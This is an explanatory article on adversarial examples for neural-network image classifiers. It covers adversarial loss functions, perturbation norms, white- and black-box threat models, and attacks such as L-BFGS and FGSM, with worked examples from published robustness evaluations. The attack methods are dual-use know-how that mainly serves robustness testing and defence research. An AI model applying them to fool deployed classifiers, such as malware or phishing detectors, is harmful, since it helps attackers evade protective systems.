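# Adversarial examples and the adversarial loss: how a changed input can make a neural network give a chosen output

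## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or a specific output the attacker has chosen. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker adds a faint pattern to its pixels. A person comparing the two pictures notices no important difference, but a neural network that named the object correctly in the original names something else in the altered version. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, show a well-known example in which a network labels a picture "pig" with 91% probability, then labels it "airliner" with 99% probability after the addition of a computed pattern scaled by 0.005.

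Inputs other than photographs can also be adversarial examples. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists speech recognition, text, video and malware detection among the affected applications. It still describes defence as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour image, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

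The softmax function turns logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "pig", "dog" and "airliner" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the order. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits of an input x, F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities, and C(x) for the label.

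An attacker who wants to change the label can use the gradient with respect to the input to find which pixels to alter and in which direction. The gradient has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which an output number, such as a logit, would change if that value alone rose slightly. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, but the chain rule of calculus gives it with little computation, by the same procedure that training uses.

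### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the input

Training begins with a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. The training algorithm computes how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it, over many examples. An attack uses the same machinery on a different set of numbers. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two problems in nearly identical form. With θ for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the input:

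- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from a set of allowed changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

The change δ is called the perturbation, and the model receives x + δ instead of x. An attacker who wants a particular label, rather than any error, replaces the quantity to be maximised with an adversarial loss to be minimised. This loss falls as the output approaches the chosen one.

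During an attack, the network still computes exactly the function that training produced. Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples should not be very surprising, since ordinary training lowers the average loss on naturally occurring data and does not account for someone who picks the worst available input.

### How large a change counts as small

Without a limit on δ the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and nobody would call the resulting label an error. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and allow only perturbations whose size does not exceed it. The measure of size is a norm, and three are in common use:

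- L∞ is the largest change to any single input value. A budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of values changed, however large each change is.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.06 gives a perturbation of size 0.06 in L∞, 1.68 in L2 and 784 in L0. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three. The single-pixel change is therefore much larger than the first in L∞, but it is the smallest change possible in L0.

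All three norms approximate whether a person would see a relevant difference, which is harder to measure. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The mismatch matters little when the change is tiny. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no eye could detect. The norms fit rotations badly, because a slight rotation changes a great many pixel values but leaves the picture looking the same to any viewer, so some researchers define the allowed set by rotations and shifts instead.

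An adversarial example can change an input more than is needed to fool the network. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), traces the common misunderstanding that the change must be as small as possible to early work that used minimal changes to study how sensitive networks are. Somebody trying to get past a detector does better to use all of the allowed change to make the wrong answer as confident as possible than to stop once the label changes. Some attackers also don't compute gradients. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

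### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks one particular output, so that a pig must become an airliner and a wombat will not do. The targeted version is the more demanding, and most of what follows concerns it. (Security researchers sometimes use "targeted" differently, for an attack on particular users or samples.)

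In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have this access, but assuming it lets designers test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to weights or gradients. The attacker can send inputs to the model, read back its scores or only its labels, and use them to estimate how to change the input. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model also works on another. Grey-box attacks fall between these two settings; for instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights.

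The term "black-box" somewhat overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker knows an image classifier takes pixels as input, and knows roughly what pictures an animal classifier was trained on.

### The discovery

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters that scored an email by adding up a weight for each word. Lowd and Meek studied the same kind of filter soon afterwards. A spammer could get past the filter and keep the message readable by disguising a few heavily weighted words or adding words typical of legitimate mail.

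For some years it seemed possible that non-linear classifiers would resist adversarial examples. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy against a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, but that strategy suited linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote and which first appeared in 2013, used the gradient instead. Its algorithm took repeated small steps that lowered the classifier's "malicious" score, and pulled the sample back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original.

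In one demonstration, the attack altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labeled it "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. The more serious test used PDF files, which the detectors judged by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword might corrupt the file, so the attack could only add keywords. Between five and ten additions got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

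Neural networks were much harder to evade at first, partly because the search for evasive samples stalled. Far from the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate", the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, the search no longer stalled and evasion became far more common.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon independently while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen label. The changes they found were almost invisible. According to Biggio and Roli, the team had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name, and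 wrote that an imperceptible perturbation can "arbitrarily change the network's prediction".

Their best-known demonstration used AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition set off the boom in deep learning. They perturbed images that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it labelled every altered image they displayed "ostrich". They had drawn the images at random and did not select among them afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. For their experiments on digits, they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AlexNet average uses the same measure, the typical change was less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

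An adversarial perturbation causes errors because of its direction, which random noise almost never matches. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, yet 51% still received the correct label. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none correct on the network for which they were made. The same paper also compares changes that are closer in size. For one small network, an adversarial distortion averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no measurable errors.

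### Three meanings of "arbitrary output"

The phrase "arbitrarily change the network's prediction" goes further than a page of ostriches. The ostrich result concerns many images and a single label. Later writers have also used similar words for quite different claims, of which three need keeping apart:

- Any input can reach any label by a small change. For every image x and every label t, some perturbation δ within the budget gives C(x + δ) = t.
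- Every label has some input. For every label t there is an image with that label, whatever the image looks like.
- Every possible output has some input. Here the output may be a full vector of numbers or a whole sentence, and the claim is that the function from inputs to outputs is surjective: no point of the output space is out of reach.

The claim that a small change can make a network give a chosen output depends on the budget, which limits the size of the change. The evidence for it comes from targeted attacks on many images with many targets. Some labels are much easier to reach than others, so the choice of targets can make an attack look more effective than it is. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, they approximated the easiest and hardest by trying 100 random targets per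 image.

It is far easier to show that some input produces each label than to show that a small change to a given input can produce it. For an ordinary classifier, one correctly classified photograph per class is enough. Mądry and colleagues report in their lecture notes that, in most cases, an attacker can also start from random noise and push it into any class. In their illustration, a single gradient step makes the classifier label some patches of noise "airplane" with at least 50% confidence. This is little evidence about whether a small change to a photograph of a pig would also produce "airplane". The two claims are equivalent only when the budget is so large that the attacker may submit any image.

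A network can produce every label without producing every possible output. A ten-class network may produce all ten labels, but no input will give any class a probability of exactly 1, because softmax gives every other class a positive probability. For richer outputs such as text, experiments can test only some of the possibilities. NIST describes an attack on speech recognition that creates a recording very similar to an existing one but transcribed as any text the attacker chooses, yet no experiment can try every sentence. Showing that a network is surjective, meaning that some input produces each possible output, therefore requires a proof, which may hold for some weights and fail for others. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a simple case of failure in attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. If the weights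 that produce the values to be combined are all zero, the layer outputs zero for every input.

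## The adversarial loss: turning "be wrong" into a number to minimise

An attacker wants the label C(x + δ) to equal the target t or, in an untargeted attack, to differ from the correct label y. Gradient methods cannot optimise for this directly, because the label is constant across whole regions of the input space and jumps where two regions meet. Its gradient is zero inside the regions and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no information about which pixels to change. For example, suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". After a small change to the pixels, the logits might be 3.9, 1.1 and 0. The photograph is now slightly closer to being classified as "dog", but its label is still "cat".

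The logits do respond to small changes, so attackers compute the adversarial loss from them. Carlini and Wagner set a condition for a targeted loss f: f(x + δ) should be zero or less exactly when the label is t. The attacker can then look for the δ that minimises

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how heavily the loss counts against the size of the change. The other common arrangement fixes the budget ε and minimises the loss alone within it.

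### Cross-entropy

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy of the correct class, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to y and log is the natural logarithm. The cross-entropy is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. An attacker can reuse it in two ways:

- The untargeted loss is log p_y, which is minus the cross-entropy of the correct class. Minimising it drives the probability of the correct class down, whichever other class gains.
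- The targeted loss is −log p_t, the cross-entropy of the target class. Minimising it drives the target's probability up.

Many papers drop the minus sign from the untargeted loss and maximise the cross-entropy instead, which comes to the same thing. With the softmax formula written out for K classes, the targeted loss is

−log p_t = log(exp(Z_1) + … + exp(Z_K)) − Z_t

It falls when the target's logit Z_t rises, and also when any other logit falls.

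The loss depends on the pixels only through the logits, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two parts. One part is the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel, which the network determines. The other is the rate at which the loss changes with each logit, which depends on the attacker's choice of loss. These second rates act as coefficients, one per class: the gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum of the logits' own gradients, each multiplied by its coefficient. For the two cross-entropy losses the coefficients are:

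- Untargeted: 1 − p_y for the correct class and −p_i for every other class i.
- Targeted: p_t − 1 for the target and p_i for every other class i.

A step that lowers the loss tends to push down the logits with positive coefficients and push up those with negative ones.

Cross-entropy does not meet Carlini and Wagner's condition when there are more than two classes. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.4. The attack has succeeded if the two other classes have 0.3 each, but it has failed if they have 0.55 and 0.05. The targeted loss is 0.92 in both cases, so the attacker has to check the label separately.

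### The margin loss and the confidence parameter

The margin loss compares the target with its strongest competitor. It is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit:

margin loss = max over i ≠ t of Z_i, minus Z_t

The targeted loss is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and negative once the target's logit is the highest, so its sign shows whether the attack has worked. The untargeted version is Z_y, the correct class's logit, minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Its sign is still the usual test of success. For example, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which studies how often random perturbations fool a classifier, counts an untargeted attack as successful when the highest wrong logit equals or exceeds the correct one.

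The coefficients of the margin loss are 1 for the strongest competitor, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class. They stay the same however confident the network is.

Carlini and Wagner add a confidence parameter, κ, which sets how far ahead the target has to be before the loss stops falling:

f = the larger of (margin loss) and −κ

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and the remaining search steps can shrink the perturbation. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than the next largest. The target's probability is then e⁵, or about 148, times that of the next most likely class. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks and raised it to make examples that would also fool a second network. In a test with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that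 fooled both rose steadily up to about κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. A margin of 20 is very large for an ordinary network. In one of Carlini and Wagner's, the absolute values of all ten logits added up to only 5.8 on average.

The margin loss has its own weakness because it uses only two logits at a time. If "cat" and "dog" both have a logit of 2 and the target "ship" has 0, the loss pushes down one of the two leaders, and the next step has to push down the other, which is then the highest. Targeted cross-entropy pushes down both at once, with coefficients of 0.47 each. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, say that the search in Carlini and Wagner's attack is often long and greedy for this reason. They consider the problem more serious for networks that output a set of labels, all of which the attacker may want to control, than for those that output a single label.

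### A worked example

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.936, "dog" 0.047 and "ship" 0.017. For the target "ship", the targeted cross-entropy is −log 0.017 = 4.07 and the margin loss is 4 − 0 = 4. The table lists the value of each loss, followed by its coefficients for cat, dog and ship. The last column repeats the calculation for a far more confident network, with logits of 40, 1 and 0.

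| Loss | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (40, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.066; coefficients 0.064, −0.047, −0.017 | −1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷; coefficients 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, −1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, −4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Targeted cross-entropy (ship) | 4.07; coefficients 0.936, 0.047, −0.983 | 40; coefficients 1, 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, −1 |
| Untargeted margin | 3; coefficients 1, −1, 0 | 39; coefficients 1, −1, 0 |
| Targeted margin (ship) | 4; coefficients 1, 0, −1 | 40; coefficients 1, 0, −1 |

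In the middle column, the two losses aimed at "ship" are nearly the same, and both mostly push "cat" down and "ship" up. The untargeted cross-entropy has much smaller coefficients because, when the network is already confident, log p_y is close to its maximum of 0, where the curve is nearly flat. It also splits its upward push among the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, with 73% going to "dog" and 27% to "ship". In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) see this split as an advantage because it keeps several wrong classes open to the search, but also as a drawback because it makes concentrating the search on one class difficult.

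Xie and colleagues also point out that the margin loss is the sum of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy losses when the target is the wrong class with the highest logit. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials appears in the two losses with opposite signs, so it cancels. In the example, the untargeted loss is −0.066 and the targeted loss for "dog" is 3.066. They add up to 3, the difference between the logits of "cat" and "dog".

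In the last column the label is still "cat", but the coefficients of the untargeted cross-entropy have shrunk to around 10⁻¹⁷. A step proportional to this gradient would leave the picture practically unchanged. The margin loss keeps the same coefficients, and the targeted cross-entropy is also unaffected.

A small gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack. Many attacks use only the sign of each entry, so 10⁻¹⁷ works as well as 1 unless the computer rounds it to zero. With logits of 40, 1 and 0, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1, so the coefficient for "cat" becomes zero while the other two remain nonzero. Once the highest logit is more than about 104 above all the others, the other probabilities also round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy is then zero in every pixel, which leaves no signs for an attack to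 use. Gaps of that size do occur. Carlini and Wagner tested networks trained by defensive distillation, a method that makes logits unusually large, and found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average.

### Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses

Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks with seven losses on 1,000 MNIST images. For each loss, they tried 20 values of the constant c and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. They also tried three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1: clipping the image after each step, clipping it inside the loss, and a change of variables that writes each pixel as a function whose value always stays in that range.

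The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation, over successful attacks only, and the success rate for attacks using the change of variables. "Random target" is the paper's average case and "hardest target" is its worst case. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of max(0, u).

| Loss | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy of the target, shifted by a constant | 4.35; 100% | 7.76; 100% |
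| f2: margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22; 44% | 2.93; 18% |
| f3: softplus of the margin between probabilities | 3.47; 44% | 3.09; 17% |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 4.03; 55% | 3.55; 24% |
| f5: minus the logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 3.58; 100% | 6.42; 100% |
| f6: margin between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47; 100% | 6.03; 100% |
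| f7: softplus of the margin between logits | 3.53; 100% | 6.20; 100% |

The three losses built from plain probabilities, f2 to f4, often failed. Their small average distortions are misleading because they cover only the successes and leave out the images that were too hard. When Carlini and Wagner instead clipped the image after each step, f2 reached 53% of the hardest targets, but its average distortion was 18.90, compared with 5.89 for the logit margin.

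The losses built from logits or logarithms succeeded every time. Cross-entropy needed the largest changes of these, at 4.35 for a random target, a quarter more than the margin loss's 3.47. With the change of variables, f2, f3 and f4 failed on most of the hardest targets, so Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven is fair only among the losses that always worked. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

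They attribute the ranking to the constant c. Close to the original image, they argue, a poor loss has a tiny gradient, so the attack doesn't move unless c is large enough for the loss to outweigh the penalty for changing the image. Once the image has moved a little, the gradient grows exponentially. The same c is then far too large, and the search moves quickly towards the target regardless of the size of the perturbation. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. For f4, the attack needed an average c of 10⁶.

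The explanation is convincing for f4, whose gradient is that of a probability. The rate at which p_t changes with the target's own logit is p_t(1 − p_t). This rate is 0.017 for "ship" in the worked example, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when the logit of "cat" is 40, and 0.25 when "ship" has a probability of one half, so no single c could suit all three points.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to f1, but it does not hold there. Differentiating a logarithm divides by p_t, which removes the small factor and leaves 1 − p_t in absolute value. At the same three points that is 0.983, 1 and 0.5. The gradient of the targeted cross-entropy is therefore largest at the start and falls as the attack makes progress, whereas their explanation requires it to start small and grow. They also found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, with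 a correlation above 0.9. If the logits have roughly constant slopes, we would expect a probability's gradient, but not that of its logarithm, to grow by a factor of half a million.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, prove a result that supports this reading. They divide a targeted attack on a classifier into three stages and approximate the gradient of the cross-entropy in each:

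- While the network is confident in some other class r, the gradient is the full difference between the gradients of two logits, that of r and that of the target.
- When no class has a probability of 0.9 or more, the gradient is a weighted sum of such differences, with weights that add up to less than 1.
- Once the network is confident in the target, the gradient approaches zero.

The last approximation is rough at the edge of its range, because the target's coefficient is still 0.1 in absolute value when the target probability is exactly 0.9. But it does show the limit of targeted cross-entropy, which reaches the target easily but then has little gradient left to increase the network's confidence. The gradient of the margin loss with a high κ doesn't fade in this way. Ozbulak and colleagues add that using only the sign of the gradient does not help once its entries are too small for the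 computer to represent. The margin loss had a reputation for being slow, but in their ImageNet experiments, which held the total perturbation equal, it was not much slower than the other losses.

The result for f5 makes it unlikely that a vanishing gradient is why cross-entropy needed changes a quarter larger. The printed formula for f5 cannot be right, since it takes the logarithm of a negative number for every probability below 1. If the intended loss was minus the logarithm of twice the target's probability, it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and has the same gradient everywhere, yet f5 needed a distortion of only 3.58, close to the margin loss's. In that case, something else in the set-up made the results for f1 and f5 differ, possibly the point at which each search counted as successful. The experiment is good evidence against losses built from plain probabilities in this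 kind of attack, but much weaker evidence against the logarithm.

### Removing the effect of scale

An untargeted attack can fail because the gradient vanishes, and a defence can cause this without making the network any more robust. Multiplying every logit of a classifier by ten leaves its predicted labels unchanged but pushes the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, which flattens the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem by attacking a published CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the input and then moves the result back into the allowed set. With cross-entropy as the loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant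 before the softmax changed no labels and made the same attack far stronger.

The margin loss keeps its gradient but still depends on the scale of the logits. In an untargeted attack, it is 3 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 30 if those logits are multiplied by ten. κ also depends on scale, because a lead of 20 means much less in a network whose logits are in the hundreds. Croce and Hein warn that a defender could in principle use extreme rescaling against this loss too.

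Their alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). It divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit and the third highest. With the sign arranged so that the attacker minimises it, the untargeted version is

DLR = (Z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The ratio is 3/4 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and also for 40, 10 and 0. Adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged too, so the loss ignores positive scaling and shifts, which can never change the label. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 while the classifier is right and turns negative when a wrong class has the highest logit. At (4, 1, 0), its gradient coefficients for cat, dog and ship are 0.063, −0.25 and 0.188. The attack therefore pushes the "dog" logit up and the "ship" logit down. Lowering the "ship" logit reduces the ratio by making the denominator larger.

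The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target were the third-highest class, as "ship" is here, the top and bottom of the fraction would be the same difference, 4 − 0, and the loss would equal 1 whatever the attacker did. Croce and Hein therefore subtract the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

targeted DLR = (Z_y − Z_t) / (highest logit − average of third- and fourth-highest logits)

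With a fourth class, "truck", at −1, the targeted loss for "ship" is 4/4.5, or 0.89.

Croce and Hein compared losses by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations, their improved version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR loss and at most 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained against L2 perturbations.

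A cross-entropy attack can overstate a single model's robustness by much more than the averages show. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the evaluation, built by Pang and colleagues, was 93.52% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy was still 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, which would have made it easily the most robust model in its group, but fell to 0.49% under the untargeted DLR attack.

Part of the remaining weakness comes from the untargeted goal, not the formula. Croce and Hein also ran the targeted DLR loss nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and counted the attack as successful if any run produced an error. Against a defence by Zhang and Wang, cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.42%, untargeted DLR at 48.96% and targeted DLR at 37.29%. Trying specific wrong classes one at a time can find errors that an untargeted attack misses,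 even when the attacker would accept any error.

Another way to deal with scale is to rescale the logits before computing the cross-entropy. The MIFPE loss (minimising the impact of floating-point errors) divides all logits by the gap between the top two and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. Logits of 40, 1 and 0 become 1.03, 0.03 and 0. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.58, and the untargeted cross-entropy has a usable slope again. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse floating-point errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after success. They identify rounding and underflow, in which a number too small to store becomes zero, as key causes of overestimated robustness. They derive a scaling factor to replace MIFPE's original factor of 1, and report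 that it produces stronger attacks than cross-entropy, margin, DLR or the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### What evaluations use in 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for measuring robustness. Croce and Hein introduced it together with the DLR loss, and it combines four attacks. One minimises untargeted cross-entropy in the sense used here, and another minimises targeted DLR for nine classes. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is a black-box random search. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, which protects the result if one loss fails. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the set even though it failed most severely, partly because it did best against defences that add randomness to the network.

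The choice of loss matters less on the strongest recent models than it did in 2020. Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy between 2 and about 9 points higher than AutoAttack did, compared with a gap of 89 points on Pang's model. The margin loss usually did better than cross-entropy, but slightly worse on a few ImageNet models. Even a combination of 17 attacks brought the robust accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 models less than one point below AutoAttack's figure.

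The best single loss in Xie and colleagues' comparison was the difference between the probability of the correct class and that of the strongest wrong class. On every model, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and margin loss. Its gradient combines the gradients of targeted and untargeted cross-entropy, weighted by the two probabilities. Their attack, which alternates between parts of this loss and the whole loss, came close to AutoAttack's results in 3% of the running time.

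This is the untargeted version of f2, one of the losses that did badly in Carlini and Wagner's table. The two results are compatible because the attacks used the gradient differently and the networks differed. A margin between probabilities has almost no gradient when the network is very confident, as the logits of 40, 1 and 0 illustrate, and Carlini and Wagner also had to balance that gradient against the size of the perturbation with one fixed constant. Xie and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget instead and used only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size did not matter as long as it was above zero. Plain cross-entropy also still worked reasonably well on their classifiers, so the probabilities had not saturated. On a network with logits in the hundreds, the probability margin would fail at the first step.

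## Minimising the loss by changing the input

After choosing a loss, an attacker has to find a perturbation that lowers it. Inception v3, a Google image classifier, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with 268,203 input values. There are too many possible combinations of changes to try, so white-box attacks start at or near the original image and use the gradient of the loss to decide how to change it.

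### Two versions of the problem

The smallest-perturbation problem fixes the outcome and asks how little change produces it:

minimise the size of δ, with C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The fixed-budget problem fixes the amount of change and asks how low the loss can go:

minimise loss(x + δ), with the size of δ at most ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

An exact solution to the smallest-perturbation problem would give each image's distance to the target class, and from those distances we could count the images an attacker could move into that class at any budget ε. The fixed-budget problem covers only one ε, but it usually takes less computation and matches the definition of robust accuracy.

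Both problems have exact solutions for a linear classifier. The one below has four inputs and three classes.

| Class | Weights | Logit at x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ship | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | 0 |

To change the output from "cat" to "ship", the attacker has to close a gap of 4 between their logits. Subtracting the ship weights from the cat weights gives (6, 2, 2, −2), the rates at which the gap changes with each input. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker narrows the gap most by changing every input by the full ε. The first three inputs go down, the fourth goes up, and the gap shrinks by (6 + 2 + 2 + 2)ε = 12ε. With ε = 0.1, the gap falls from 4 to 2.8. Cat and ship tie at ε = 1/3. At ε = 0.35, the logits are 1.2 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 1.4 for ship, so the network outputs "ship".

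Under L2, the smallest change that closes the gap alters the first input most, because that input has three times the influence of any other. This change is (−1/2, −1/6, −1/6, 1/6), which is proportional to the weights of the gap and has an L2 length of 4/√48 ≈ 0.577. The L∞ solution has a greater L2 length, 0.667, but its largest change to any input is smaller than the L2 solution's 0.5.

"Dog" starts with a higher logit than "ship", but reaching it takes a larger change to the input. The gap between the cat and dog logits is 3, and its weights on the input are (4, 1, 2, −1). A sign step of size ε therefore narrows the gap by 8ε and closes it at ε = 0.375.

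With a budget of 0.3, the best step still leaves the score for "ship" 0.4 below the score for "cat". This proves that no allowed input gets the label "ship", because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes with the input, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists.

### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues attacked the smallest-perturbation problem in L2. They replaced the condition on the label with a loss and minimised

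c · size of δ + loss(x + δ)

over images with values between 0 and 1. Here c multiplies the size of the perturbation. In Carlini and Wagner's version it multiplies the loss, so a large c means the opposite.

The method runs one search inside another. For a given c, the inner search uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates from its last few gradients how the slope is changing and picks a better direction than the latest gradient alone would give. A box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps the pixels in range. The outer search then checks the label and adjusts c. If c is too large, the perturbation stays small and the label doesn't change. If c is too small, the attack succeeds with more distortion than it needs. The best value is the largest c that still gives the target label. (The paper asks for the minimum c, which makes sense only if c multiplies the loss.)

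For a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, this procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so Szegedy and colleagues present their perturbations as approximations to the smallest ones. The method is also slow, because every new value of c requires another optimisation for the same image.

### The fast gradient sign method

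A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that needs one gradient and one step. They wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them during training.

Their method treats the network as if it were linear near x. Let g be the gradient of the adversarial loss at x. For a small perturbation,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

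An L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can minimise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest value of gᵢδᵢ comes from δᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is negative, it comes from δᵢ = ε. The best move under the approximation is therefore

δ = −ε · sign(g)

and it lowers the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The size of gᵢ affects how much the loss falls, but not how far the pixel moves. In an untargeted attack that maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class, the minus sign becomes a plus. Either way, this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

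Under an L2 budget, which limits all the entries of the change together, the same argument gives a best step of −ε times the gradient divided by its L2 norm.

In the four-input example, FGSM gives the sign step already calculated, with either targeted cross-entropy or the margin loss, because both gradients have the signs (+, +, +, −). The method is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

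FGSM also worked on neural networks when the goal was any wrong label rather than a chosen one. With the same budget, it made a maxout network (a neural network with piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

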